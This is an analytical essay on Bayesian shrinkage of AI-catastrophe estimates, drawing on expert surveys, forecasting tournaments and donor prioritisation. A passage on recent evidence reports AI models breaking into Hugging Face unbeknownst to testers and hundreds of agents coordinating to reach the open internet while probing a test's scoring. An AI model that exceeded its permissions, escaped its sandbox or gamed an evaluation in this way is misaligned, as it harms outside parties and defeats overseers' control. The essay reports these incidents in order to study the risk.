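In 2011, Karnofsky doubted that the Singularity Institute could help, and Amodei said the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. Both now work at Anthropic, an AI company Amodei co-founded in 2021 and Karnofsky joined in 2025.

Karnofsky changed his mind while he was running Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he announced that AI risk would be one of its major priorities, because he considered it extremely important, neglected by other funders and reasonably tractable. He wrote that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He held that figure with moderate confidence, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%. Although these are probabilities of the technology arriving rather than of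 it killing anyone, they are far larger than the infinitesimal chances he had dismissed as Pascal's muggings. By 2021 he thought transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

Amodei's test in 2011 was whether anyone knew enough about a future threat to act on it. In 2016 he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine-learning systems. One is that a cleaning robot might learn to earn its reward by covering up a mess instead of removing it. The paper argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines. If that is right, even someone unsure about the larger danger could do useful work. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10% to 25%.

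Neither had to give up shrinkage to reach these views. In the first section's example, halving the error in the AI safety estimate put AI safety ahead of the malaria charity. A donor who thinks the problem has become better understood can use the same formula and get a different ranking.

This is still weak evidence that they are right. Anthropic sells AI systems and presents itself as serious about safety, so it benefits when people believe that AI is powerful and that safety research works. Its leaders and employees have careers and reputations that depend on those beliefs, and often a lot of money too. Karnofsky and Amodei had changed their minds by 2016, before Anthropic existed, so its success can't explain the change, though it could make it harder for them to change back.

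Karnofsky and Amodei aren't independent sources either. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to the AI company OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, was one of its own technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

People also remember these two because they changed their minds. Someone who considered AI risk in 2011 and remained unconvinced probably moved on to other work and had little reason to write about it again. Picking the best-known converts is also a form of selection, and a fair test would follow everyone who assessed the argument at the time.

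Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, never gave all its money to AI safety. Its largest grant was for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It contributed $212 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and GiveWell contributed another $64 million. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death prevented.

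## Which prior to shrink toward

The shrinkage formula combines a prior with an estimate, but the donor has to choose the prior. Two donors who agree on the estimate for AI safety and on its likely error can still disagree about the adjusted value. Their priors may differ in shape, which determines how rare extreme values are, or in reference class, which is the group of projects or causes that the prior describes.

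### How the shape affects large claims

With the normal prior of the earlier examples and an error of fixed size, the correction grows in proportion to the claim. Tweedie's formula shows what happens under other priors. It holds when the errors follow a normal curve with a known standard deviation σ:

adjusted value = x + σ² × d/dx log m(x)

Here x is the estimate and m(x) is the density of observed estimates, errors included, which describes how common estimates near x are. The last term is the slope of log m, the proportional rate at which the density changes at x. If higher estimates are rarer, the slope is negative and the adjusted value is below x. If the density falls steeply, lower true values are much more common, so an estimate of x is more likely to be a lower true value plus an upward error.

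Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the slope is −x / (1 + σ²), which gives the shrinkage formula again. Under a prior with an exponential tail, the density falls by the same fraction with every added unit, so the slope is constant and every large claim gets the same correction. With a power-law tail and an exponent of 2, doubling the value cuts the density to a quarter. The slope is then about −2/x, and the correction fades as the claim grows. With an error of 1, and an exponential tail whose slope is −1, the adjusted values are:

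| Estimate | Normal prior | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 99.98 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 | 999.998 |

*Inference on High-Dimensional Sparse Count Data* (2015) proves a similar result for count data. Under its heavy-tailed prior, the correction to the logarithm of an observed count approaches zero as the count grows.

The formula doesn't include the prior. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that anyone who knows m can therefore calculate the adjusted value without specifying a prior. The statistician Bradley Efron suggested estimating m from a large collection of estimates, and *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes how he used this approach to correct for selection. But a donor who wants to adjust an extreme claim needs to know σ, as well as m at the extreme end, where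 there are very few estimates.

### Errors that multiply

If a rough calculation multiplies several guesses together and one guess is ten times too high, the result is also ten times too high. This makes an error of fixed size unrealistic, so titotal's simulation multiplies each true probability by a random factor. It draws the true probabilities from a power law with an exponent of 2.

On a logarithmic scale, a power law becomes an exponential curve and a multiplied error becomes an added one. The correction then subtracts the same constant from the logarithm of every claimed value, which means dividing every claimed value by the same number. If s is the standard deviation of the error in natural-log units (an order of magnitude is about 2.3 of these), the median true value is the estimate times exp(−s²). The mean is higher, at the estimate times exp(−s²/2), because a few of the possible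 true values are very large.

So a claim ten times as large still has ten times the adjusted value. In Karnofsky's model, a claim of X has an adjusted value of X / (X² + 1). The error also grows with the claim in his model, but his normal prior makes very large claims worth less than modest ones.

The simple result ignores the limits on the prior. titotal's power law has a floor of one in ten million, and no probability can exceed 100%. The table shows how much those limits matter for an estimate of 1%:

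| Error (orders of magnitude) | Divide the estimate by, ignoring the limits | Divide it by, with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 390 | 190 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 850 |

With an error of two orders of magnitude, the simple result puts the median true value at about six in a trillion, which is impossible because the prior has a floor of one in ten million. As the error grows, the answer depends less on the estimate and more on that floor. An uninformative estimate would leave the donor with the prior's average, about 1 in 620,000. If the floor were one in ten thousand, that average would be about 1 in 1,100.

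The exponent matters even more. For an exponent a, the mean is the estimate times exp(−(a − 1.5) × s²), again ignoring the limits. With an exponent of 3, an error of one order of magnitude divides the estimate by about 2,800 instead of 14. With an exponent of 1.5, the mean equals the estimate, however large the error is.

The limits reduce this contrast but don't remove it. For a 1% estimate with an error of one and a half orders of magnitude, the adjusted value is about 0.005% with an exponent of 2 and about 0.4% with an exponent of 1.5. titotal has used both exponents, and the choice between them changes the expected value of work on the threat by a factor of about 70.

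### Ord's objection to normal and log-normal priors

Ord had raised the question of the prior's shape in 2011, in the comments on Karnofsky's post for GiveWell. He thought a donor should make the Bayesian adjustment with whatever distribution fits the case. For published estimates of health programmes, he would have assumed a roughly log-normal prior, one that looks normal on a logarithmic scale. He called this a useful approximation even though it fails at both ends. Some programmes do harm, which a log-normal curve can't represent, and others save about as much money as they cost, which makes the good done per dollar arbitrarily large.

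Ord thought that normal and log-normal priors were both wrong for Pascal's mugging and for the risks he had discussed in a paper on the chance that a safety argument is flawed. He didn't explain why, because he considered the explanation too far off topic.

Karnofsky replied that such priors were a more reasonable approximation in these cases than Ord seemed to think, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on them. Another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, gave Karnofsky some support by redoing the calculation with log-normal distributions, using means instead of medians. He still found it very hard to get a high adjusted value from a sufficiently uncertain estimate.

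Karnofsky was right that steep discounts don't require a normal prior, since a power law with an exponent of 2 can cut an estimate 850-fold. But his more surprising conclusion, that a rough claim counts for less as it gets larger, depends on the prior's shape. It fails under a power law, and under a log-normal prior when errors multiply. He considered a prior reasonable only if the chance of a value above X falls faster than X rises. A power law meets that condition only if its exponent is above 2, so titotal's prior, with an exponent of 2, narrowly fails it.

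Historical evidence also counts against a normal prior. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a normal curve, the chance of a value more than seven standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 800 billion. A donor who had fitted such a curve to ordinary charities would have concluded that the evidence for vaccines was almost certainly a mistake.

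### Planning for one's own mistakes

Even with a log-normal prior, a sceptical donor can be drawn to very large claims. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) makes this point in a dialogue. Pascal has given his wallet to a stranger who promised him 10¹⁸ days of happy life in return. He thought there was a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance that the stranger was honest, so he expected to gain 100 happy days for a wallet worth one day. His friend Arnauld suggests planning ahead for the possibility that Pascal will misjudge such tiny probabilities.

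They begin with a simple case in which half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger offers a reward that would give Pascal a 50% profit on average if his guess were right. If he guesses the higher probability, the offer is worth only about 0.75 days to him, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to offer 10,000 times as much to compensate. That offer is worth more than 7,500 days, so he should accept it even though the mugger seems less honest.

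The dialogue then turns to a more realistic model, in which both the prior and Pascal's errors are normal in log odds, which for tiny probabilities is practically the same as log-normal. Even though errors on this scale are equally likely to go either way, they make estimates too high on average, because a tenfold overestimate adds more than a tenfold underestimate takes away. The prior is centred at 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the errors have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld says Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. Pascal would turn down an offer that seemed to return 100 times the value of his wallet, but accept one that seemed to return 1,000 times.

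The figure of 225 doesn't follow from those settings. With the prior's centre at 10⁻¹⁶, Bayes's rule gives an average true probability about 2.6 times higher than the estimate, because a few much larger probabilities dominate the average. A discount of 225 would require a centre of about 10⁻²⁰. In either case, the adjustment is finite and depends only on the estimated probability, so a mugger can always overcome a discount by promising more.

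Karnofsky's normal prior prevents this because it applies to the total value of the action, so a bigger promise is automatically less credible. Russell's prior applies only to the probability and leaves the size of the reward unadjusted. A donor who adjusts the probability of an AI catastrophe but not the number of future lives at stake is in Pascal's position, because a large enough number of lives will outweigh any scepticism about the probability.

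### Whether health work tells us anything about AI

Jim Buhler, who commented on titotal's simulation in July 2026, accepts shrinkage within global health. Most health programmes are not spectacularly effective, so if a rough calculation shows a little-studied one beating the best-proven one, the calculation is probably too optimistic. But he doubts that he has any "cross-cause prior" that would lead him to expect existential-risk work to be about as good as health work. The two are so different that he would expect the existential-risk project to be either far better or far worse than everything in health. Without such a prior, he doesn't think the optimizer's curse justifies lowering the estimate for the existential-risk project.

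Buhler's objection is a good reason not to use the average health programme as the prior mean for AI safety. But expecting a project to be either far above or far below health work is also a prior, one with two peaks. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an AI project is worth either 0 or 100 times as much as a health programme, and that a donor's estimate is 100 with an error of 200. If the donor initially thought the two values equally likely, the adjusted value is 53. If the donor initially gave the higher value a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 0.11. Because the estimate's error is so large, the donor's ranking depends almost entirely on these initial odds, and Buhler gives no way to choose them.

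The main reason to want a cross-cause prior is that the donor has to decide where to spend the next dollar. Choosing between malaria nets and AI safety already requires a common scale, and a prior on that scale is what the donor expects from an action before seeing its estimate. *On Priors* argues for a single prior for all interventions and calculates adjusted values with both a log-normal and a power-law version to see how much the results depend on the shape of the prior.

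A single prior can allow for differences between causes as well as between projects within a cause. Suppose, again with fictional figures, that projects within a cause typically differ by half an order of magnitude and that the averages for different causes differ by one order of magnitude. Suppose also that a project's estimate is 1,000 times the overall average, with an error of one order of magnitude. If a donor treated the project as one more health programme and used only the spread within a cause, its median value after adjustment would be about 4 times the average. If they included the spread between causes, it would be about 46 times the average. Not knowing how AI safety compares with health therefore widens the prior and weakens the shrinkage, but doesn't eliminate it.

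*Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) formalizes this idea. It replaces m, the density of all estimates, with the density of estimates for items that share known features. A donor could use this method to adjust a malaria estimate based on the distribution of malaria estimates. It would help much less with AI safety, because there are few estimates and no final results to compare them with.

A commenter on the GiveWell post, Brian Slesinsky, proposed avoiding the problem with an artificial prior. Donors would imagine a contest for the best charity of the year and give each of N entrants a 1 in N chance of winning, so they would only have to argue about N. Karnofsky rejected this, as he rejected weak priors, because it throws away information.

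### One estimate, two priors

Even limiting the reference class to health doesn't settle the prior. In the same discussion, David Barry, a supporter of GiveWell, tried to work out which priors could explain why GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed. He started from a rounded estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, save a life for $100. He assumed that this put them in the best 5% of charities and that cost-effectiveness was log-normal, which made them about 1.65 standard deviations better than average.

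How far that is in dollars depends on how much charities differ. Barry thought GiveWell would say that the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude. One standard deviation is then a factor of ten, and the average charity on the logarithmic scale saves a life for about $4,500. He thought Giving What We Can would say that they span only one order of magnitude, which puts the average at about $260. The same $100 estimate is therefore consistent with two prior expectations that differ by a factor of 17.

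Four days later, Barry realised that he had left out a step, because the $100 estimate also needed adjusting. The last two columns of this table add that step for two sizes of error, using the log-normal version of the shrinkage formula:

| Range of the middle 95% | Prior expectation per life | Adjusted, error of half an order of magnitude | Adjusted, error of two orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
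| 1 order of magnitude | $260 | $210 | $250 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | $670 | $260 | $600 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | $1,700 | $240 | $1,200 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | $4,500 | $210 | $2,100 |

With a fairly accurate estimate, the priors give almost the same answer, because a wide spread makes the average charity worse but an exceptional charity more believable, and these effects roughly cancel. With a very rough estimate, the effects no longer cancel, and the answers differ by a factor of eight. Barry concluded that the prior is very important, which is true for speculative causes but may not be for grounded ones.

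Karnofsky worried that numbers like these could distract people from what the estimates leave out. Barry still thought the exercise was worth doing, because it can reveal a disagreement and show roughly how much it matters, and because some people's intuitions are wrong.

### How widely cost-effectiveness varies

Barry guessed at the spread, but some data exist. The Disease Control Priorities Project, the reference work behind his $100 figure, gives estimates from about $1 to about $10,000 per year of healthy life. That range looks like the four orders of magnitude that Barry attributed to GiveWell.

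But published estimates vary more than true values do, because they include errors. When errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the error variance. If the middle 95% of estimates cover four orders of magnitude, their standard deviation is about one order of magnitude. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.87, and the middle 95% of them cover about 3.5 orders of magnitude. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, that range is only 2.4. The best programmes would still be far better than typical ones, but by much less than in the published estimates.

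At least one of the errors was bigger than that. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports that GiveWell investigated the project's deworming estimate later in 2011, and that the researchers who produced it confirmed major mistakes. The $3.40 per healthy year that Crouch had used to recommend Deworm the World should have been about $326. According to Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases: are they cost effective to treat*, the schistosomiasis figure was also about 100 times too low, because of a misplaced decimal point. If the cost per life rises by the same factor, Barry's $100 becomes $10,000, which is worse than even his more sceptical prior expectation. These estimates had been among the most impressive in the collection, which is where the optimizer's curse would lead us to look for mistakes.

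Evidence from other fields is harder to use. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the results Eva Vivalt collected from evaluations of development programmes look closer to a normal curve than to a power law. If the good done per dollar followed a normal curve, there would be much less to gain from searching for the best cause. But such results are usually effect sizes, which measure a change relative to how much people normally differ on that outcome. A programme that improves chess scores can have the same effect size as one that improves children's health, and effect sizes leave out the cost. They are therefore weak evidence of how much the good done per dollar varies.

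In the comments on titotal's post, MaxReith offered another comparison for the size of threats. In the United States, 22 causes of death each account for between 1% and 10% of all deaths, and many more account for much smaller shares. These figures compare different kinds of threat, whereas titotal's datasets on wars, floods and asteroids each cover only one kind. But they cover things that kill people every year, and the pattern may not extend to events that have never happened.

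Health data can still help set the width of a cross-cause prior. If true values within health alone cover two or three orders of magnitude, a prior for all causes should probably be at least that wide, so a donor shouldn't dismiss AI safety merely because its estimated value is 100 times that of a typical health programme. The data are much less useful for deciding where to centre the prior for AI safety, because no health trial measures whether AI research prevents catastrophes. Nor can we use them to determine how heavy its upper tail is, since the most extreme figures in the health data included the deworming mistakes.

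## How large the errors in AI-risk estimates are

The correction also depends on the size of the error. Under titotal's power-law prior, a 1% estimate is divided by 14 if the error is one order of magnitude and by 850 if it is two. He chose two because experts' answers differ so widely. But the spread of their answers is an uncertain guide to the error, since experts can disagree even when one of them is right, and they can all agree and be wrong.

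### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to settle such estimates by debate was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on the various risks and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was to put both groups in teams, offer prizes for accuracy and let them converge on good estimates, but they didn't converge.

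The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, about an eighth of that. They also gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Longterm Wiki puts the median expert's estimate for extinction from any cause at 6%, so AI made up about half of the extinction risk that experts estimated.

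Individual answers differed much more than the medians. With seven answers of exactly zero left out, the middle 90% of answers on extinction caused by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. If the answers follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude, fairly close to titotal's figure of two.

We could in principle use forecasters' past accuracy to decide whom to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

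Both groups, however, underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, experts had given the advances that later occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to distrust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, since someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

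### Newer surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The research group published the latest in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. It wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. They put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The median was 5% in the 2023 survey.

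Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. On a logarithmic scale, that is a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude, clearly less than in the tournament. This figure is rough because answers can fall far below 10% but can't rise above 100%.

The same researchers also predicted when AI would arrive. They gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. If a change of wording can shift the answer by 56 years, the respondents probably don't have settled estimates of when AI will arrive, and there's little reason to think their estimates of extinction are more settled.

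The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in May and June 2026, it defined an AI catastrophe as one in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
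|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow.

Other 2026 surveys asked about different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes one by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes one by the news site Cybernews, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes one by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

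| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 270 experts (MIT) | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over 40% of them gave at least 10% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts (Svenska Dagbladet) | Extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, while some said too little is known to estimate |
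| AI systems (Automatic AI Risks Outlook) | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Less than 5% |

People give estimates of about 10% for very different events. The MIT experts gave 10% for a million deaths within five years, and the panel gave it for hundreds of millions of deaths by 2100 if progress is rapid. It is also the AI Impacts median for extinction or permanent loss of power. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates can't all be careful measurements on the same scale. Some people may be using 10% to mean that a danger is serious but not likely.

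Estimates also vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event. In 2023, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5% in response to a nearly identical question. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, though the differences in wording and date may also explain part of the gap.

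### Agreement and shared mistakes

As with Karnofsky's repeated estimates, averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The average then has this error:

error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

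As n grows, the second term disappears and the error approaches s × √ρ. The spread that a survey measures behaves differently. It is about s × √(1 − ρ), because forecasters can't differ by an error they have in common. With s at two orders of magnitude:

| Correlation | Spread among forecasters | Error of the average, 30 forecasters | Error of the average, 1,500 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
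| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

As the correlation between forecasters' errors rises, the forecasters agree more and their average becomes less accurate. If half of the error variance is shared, asking 1,500 people instead of 30 barely improves the average. Under titotal's prior, a donor should divide a 1% estimate by about 1.4 if its error is 0.37, but by about 150 if its error is 1.44.

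Averaging removes noise, as titotal's critics rightly said, but how much it removes depends on ρ, the correlation between the estimators' errors, which can't be inferred from the spread of their answers. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' answers have a spread of about one order of magnitude. If their errors were independent, the average of some 1,500 answers would be accurate to within about 6%, and nobody should believe that an estimate of the probability of human extinction is that accurate. If ρ is 0.5, the shared error, which averaging doesn't remove, is as large as the visible spread, and if ρ is 0.8, it is twice as large.

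We can compare forecasters' errors only on questions whose answers are now known. On those questions in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, so some of the errors canceled out. But many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. On AI progress, experts and superforecasters were wrong in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts couldn't have corrected the error.

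The correlation may well be high for AI catastrophe, because forecasters read the same arguments and have no outcomes to check their forecasts against. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, writes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". If so, agreement within a camp is weak evidence. In the Nordic survey, the highest answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. They may have reached their answers separately, but agreement among three colleagues should count for less than agreement among three strangers. Forecasts by AI systems probably also add less than they seem to, because these systems learned from what people wrote.

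The spread also leaves out how unsure each forecaster is. Across all the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to uncertainty within each expert's forecast. If the same split held for AI catastrophe, a spread of one order of magnitude between experts would correspond to a total uncertainty of about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

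### What recent evidence has changed

A donation to AI safety prevents a catastrophe only if AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, it acts against people's intentions, such acts can grow into a catastrophe, and the safety work makes that less likely. A donor who multiplies estimates for these four conditions also combines their errors. If the errors are independent, the square of the total error on a logarithmic scale is the sum of their squares. Suppose (with made-up figures) that the errors are 0.3, 0.5, 1.5 and 1 orders of magnitude, which gives a total of 1.9. Eliminating the first two lowers the total only to 1.8, while halving the third lowers it to 1.4.

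Evidence about the first link, capability, has improved the most. METR, an independent research group, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the panel answered in spring 2026, AI systems could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. As a group, they were more sceptical about AI progress than the experts in 2022, but they now expect faster progress than the experts do.

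People still disagree about how AI will progress. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to match the research staff of an AI company in 2027. Over half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think that general human-level AI needs another technological breakthrough. But people can check such forecasts within a few years, and the results so far have narrowed the error and raised the estimate.

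Even so, settling the question of capability would remove little of the total error. In the panel's figures for 2100, rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does. For a donor who thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely, this uncertainty adds an error of about 0.35 orders of magnitude. If the donor's total error is 2 orders of magnitude, learning which will happen would lower it to 1.97.

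Misaligned behaviour, the second link, has now been observed. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* compared the argument for AI catastrophe with the record since 2023 and found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that people couldn't correct. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The researchers running the test hadn't known. METR found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

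After this incident, someone who had given a 30% chance that AI systems would attack outsiders without permission should put it near 100%, which by itself roughly triples the product of the four links' probabilities. That leaves little room for error on that narrow claim. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked. A donor needs to know whether far more capable systems would pursue goals that endanger people and keep pursuing them when people try to stop them. The incident makes that more plausible, but we can't infer from it how likely it is.

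The third link, from incident to catastrophe, is where I would expect most of the error to lie.

The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters give 70%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median expert gives 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

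Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which we can observe. We could if a catastrophe were an ordinary accident on a larger scale. A 62% chance of at least one harmful event corresponds to about one expected event. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times the threshold of 50 deaths. If deaths from AI followed a power law with an exponent of 2, the chance of a catastrophe that large by 2050 would be about 1 in 16 million. With an exponent of 1.5, it would be about 1 in 4,000. Both figures are far below the panel's 1% to 5%.

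The panel's forecasts therefore make sense only if a catastrophe would happen differently from most accidents, for example because AI systems work against the people trying to contain them. Counts of crashes and software failures would then be of little use for estimating the risk. The Hugging Face break-in is more relevant, because the agents coordinated and got past their restrictions, but an intrusion into one company is far less severe than hundreds of millions of deaths. It gives some reason to raise the estimate for this link but hardly narrows its error. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one, and no incident so far has settled that question.

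The new evidence on the fourth link, the effect of safety work, is mostly about what companies and governments are willing to do. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before, the panel's median expert had given even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Governments evidently can restrict AI models, so policy work has something to influence. But the suspension is not evidence about whether such restrictions make a catastrophe less likely.

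OpenAI says that Astra, released in September 2026, is safer than its predecessors, but Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes that it may also be less transparent, according to Insider.gr. If people can see less of how a model reaches its decisions, better behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that the model is safe. These technical findings also don't narrow the error for this link or clearly move the estimate.

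Surveys don't measure how much safety work would reduce the risk. The MIT experts' 10% estimate assumes no additional safeguards, so a donor would have to subtract the risk that would remain with safeguards to find their benefit. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research, which shows that they value the work but doesn't show how much it achieves. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will regulate AI. If so, a low forecast already includes some of the benefit of safety work, and it would be a mistake to treat the forecast as a reason not to fund that work.

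### Whether the estimate is still speculative

Some researchers think the objection that AI risk is speculative is out of date. On this view, people have now watched AI systems plan, coordinate and escape, so they no longer have to rely on arguments about hypothetical machines. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, puts the chance that misaligned AI disrupts ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20%, according to Wennerberg. His figure covers wars and the release of biological weapons as well as death or enslavement by AI.

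In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the estimates of 2026 are no more rigorous than those of 2024, because no validated model or method produces them. They object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence before acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from how much the predictions differ. The Irish Times quotes her as saying that they are "all over the place because we are clueless".

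Christiano and Shlegeris have the better case on capability and misbehaviour, where anyone can now compare predictions with what AI systems did. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on extinction, which nobody has observed, and on the step that leads to it. Disagreement alone doesn't show that every estimate is worthless, though Véliz implies it does, and agreement wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate. Geoffrey Hinton accepted something from both sides when he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

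The evidence from 2026 has raised a donor's estimate of AI risk more than it has narrowed the error. The best-supported steps in the estimate were probably never the main source of error. To get the total error below one order of magnitude, a donor would need to know the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe to within a factor of ten or so, and neither surveys nor incidents provide that precision.

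## Whether the correction changes which cause comes first

A donor who knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe still couldn't say whether the next dollar should go to AI safety or to malaria nets. That depends on how much good the dollar does:

good done per extra dollar = harm of the catastrophe × fall in its probability per extra dollar

The fall in probability depends on the size of the risk, its tractability (the share of the risk that a given amount of work removes) and how much others have already spent. Earlier donors have usually funded the most promising projects, so the next dollar tends to achieve less than the average dollar before it.

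Each factor adds error to the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the error is one order of magnitude for the risk, one for tractability and half an order for the effect of earlier spending. If these errors are independent, the total is √(1² + 1² + 0.5²), or 1.5 orders of magnitude. Learning the exact risk would lower the total only to 1.1.

In the comments on titotal's simulation, simon adds that a donor has to estimate the risk and the impact together. For example, AI might be most dangerous in the futures where safety research achieves least. Multiplying the average risk by the average tractability would then overestimate the expected benefit of the research.

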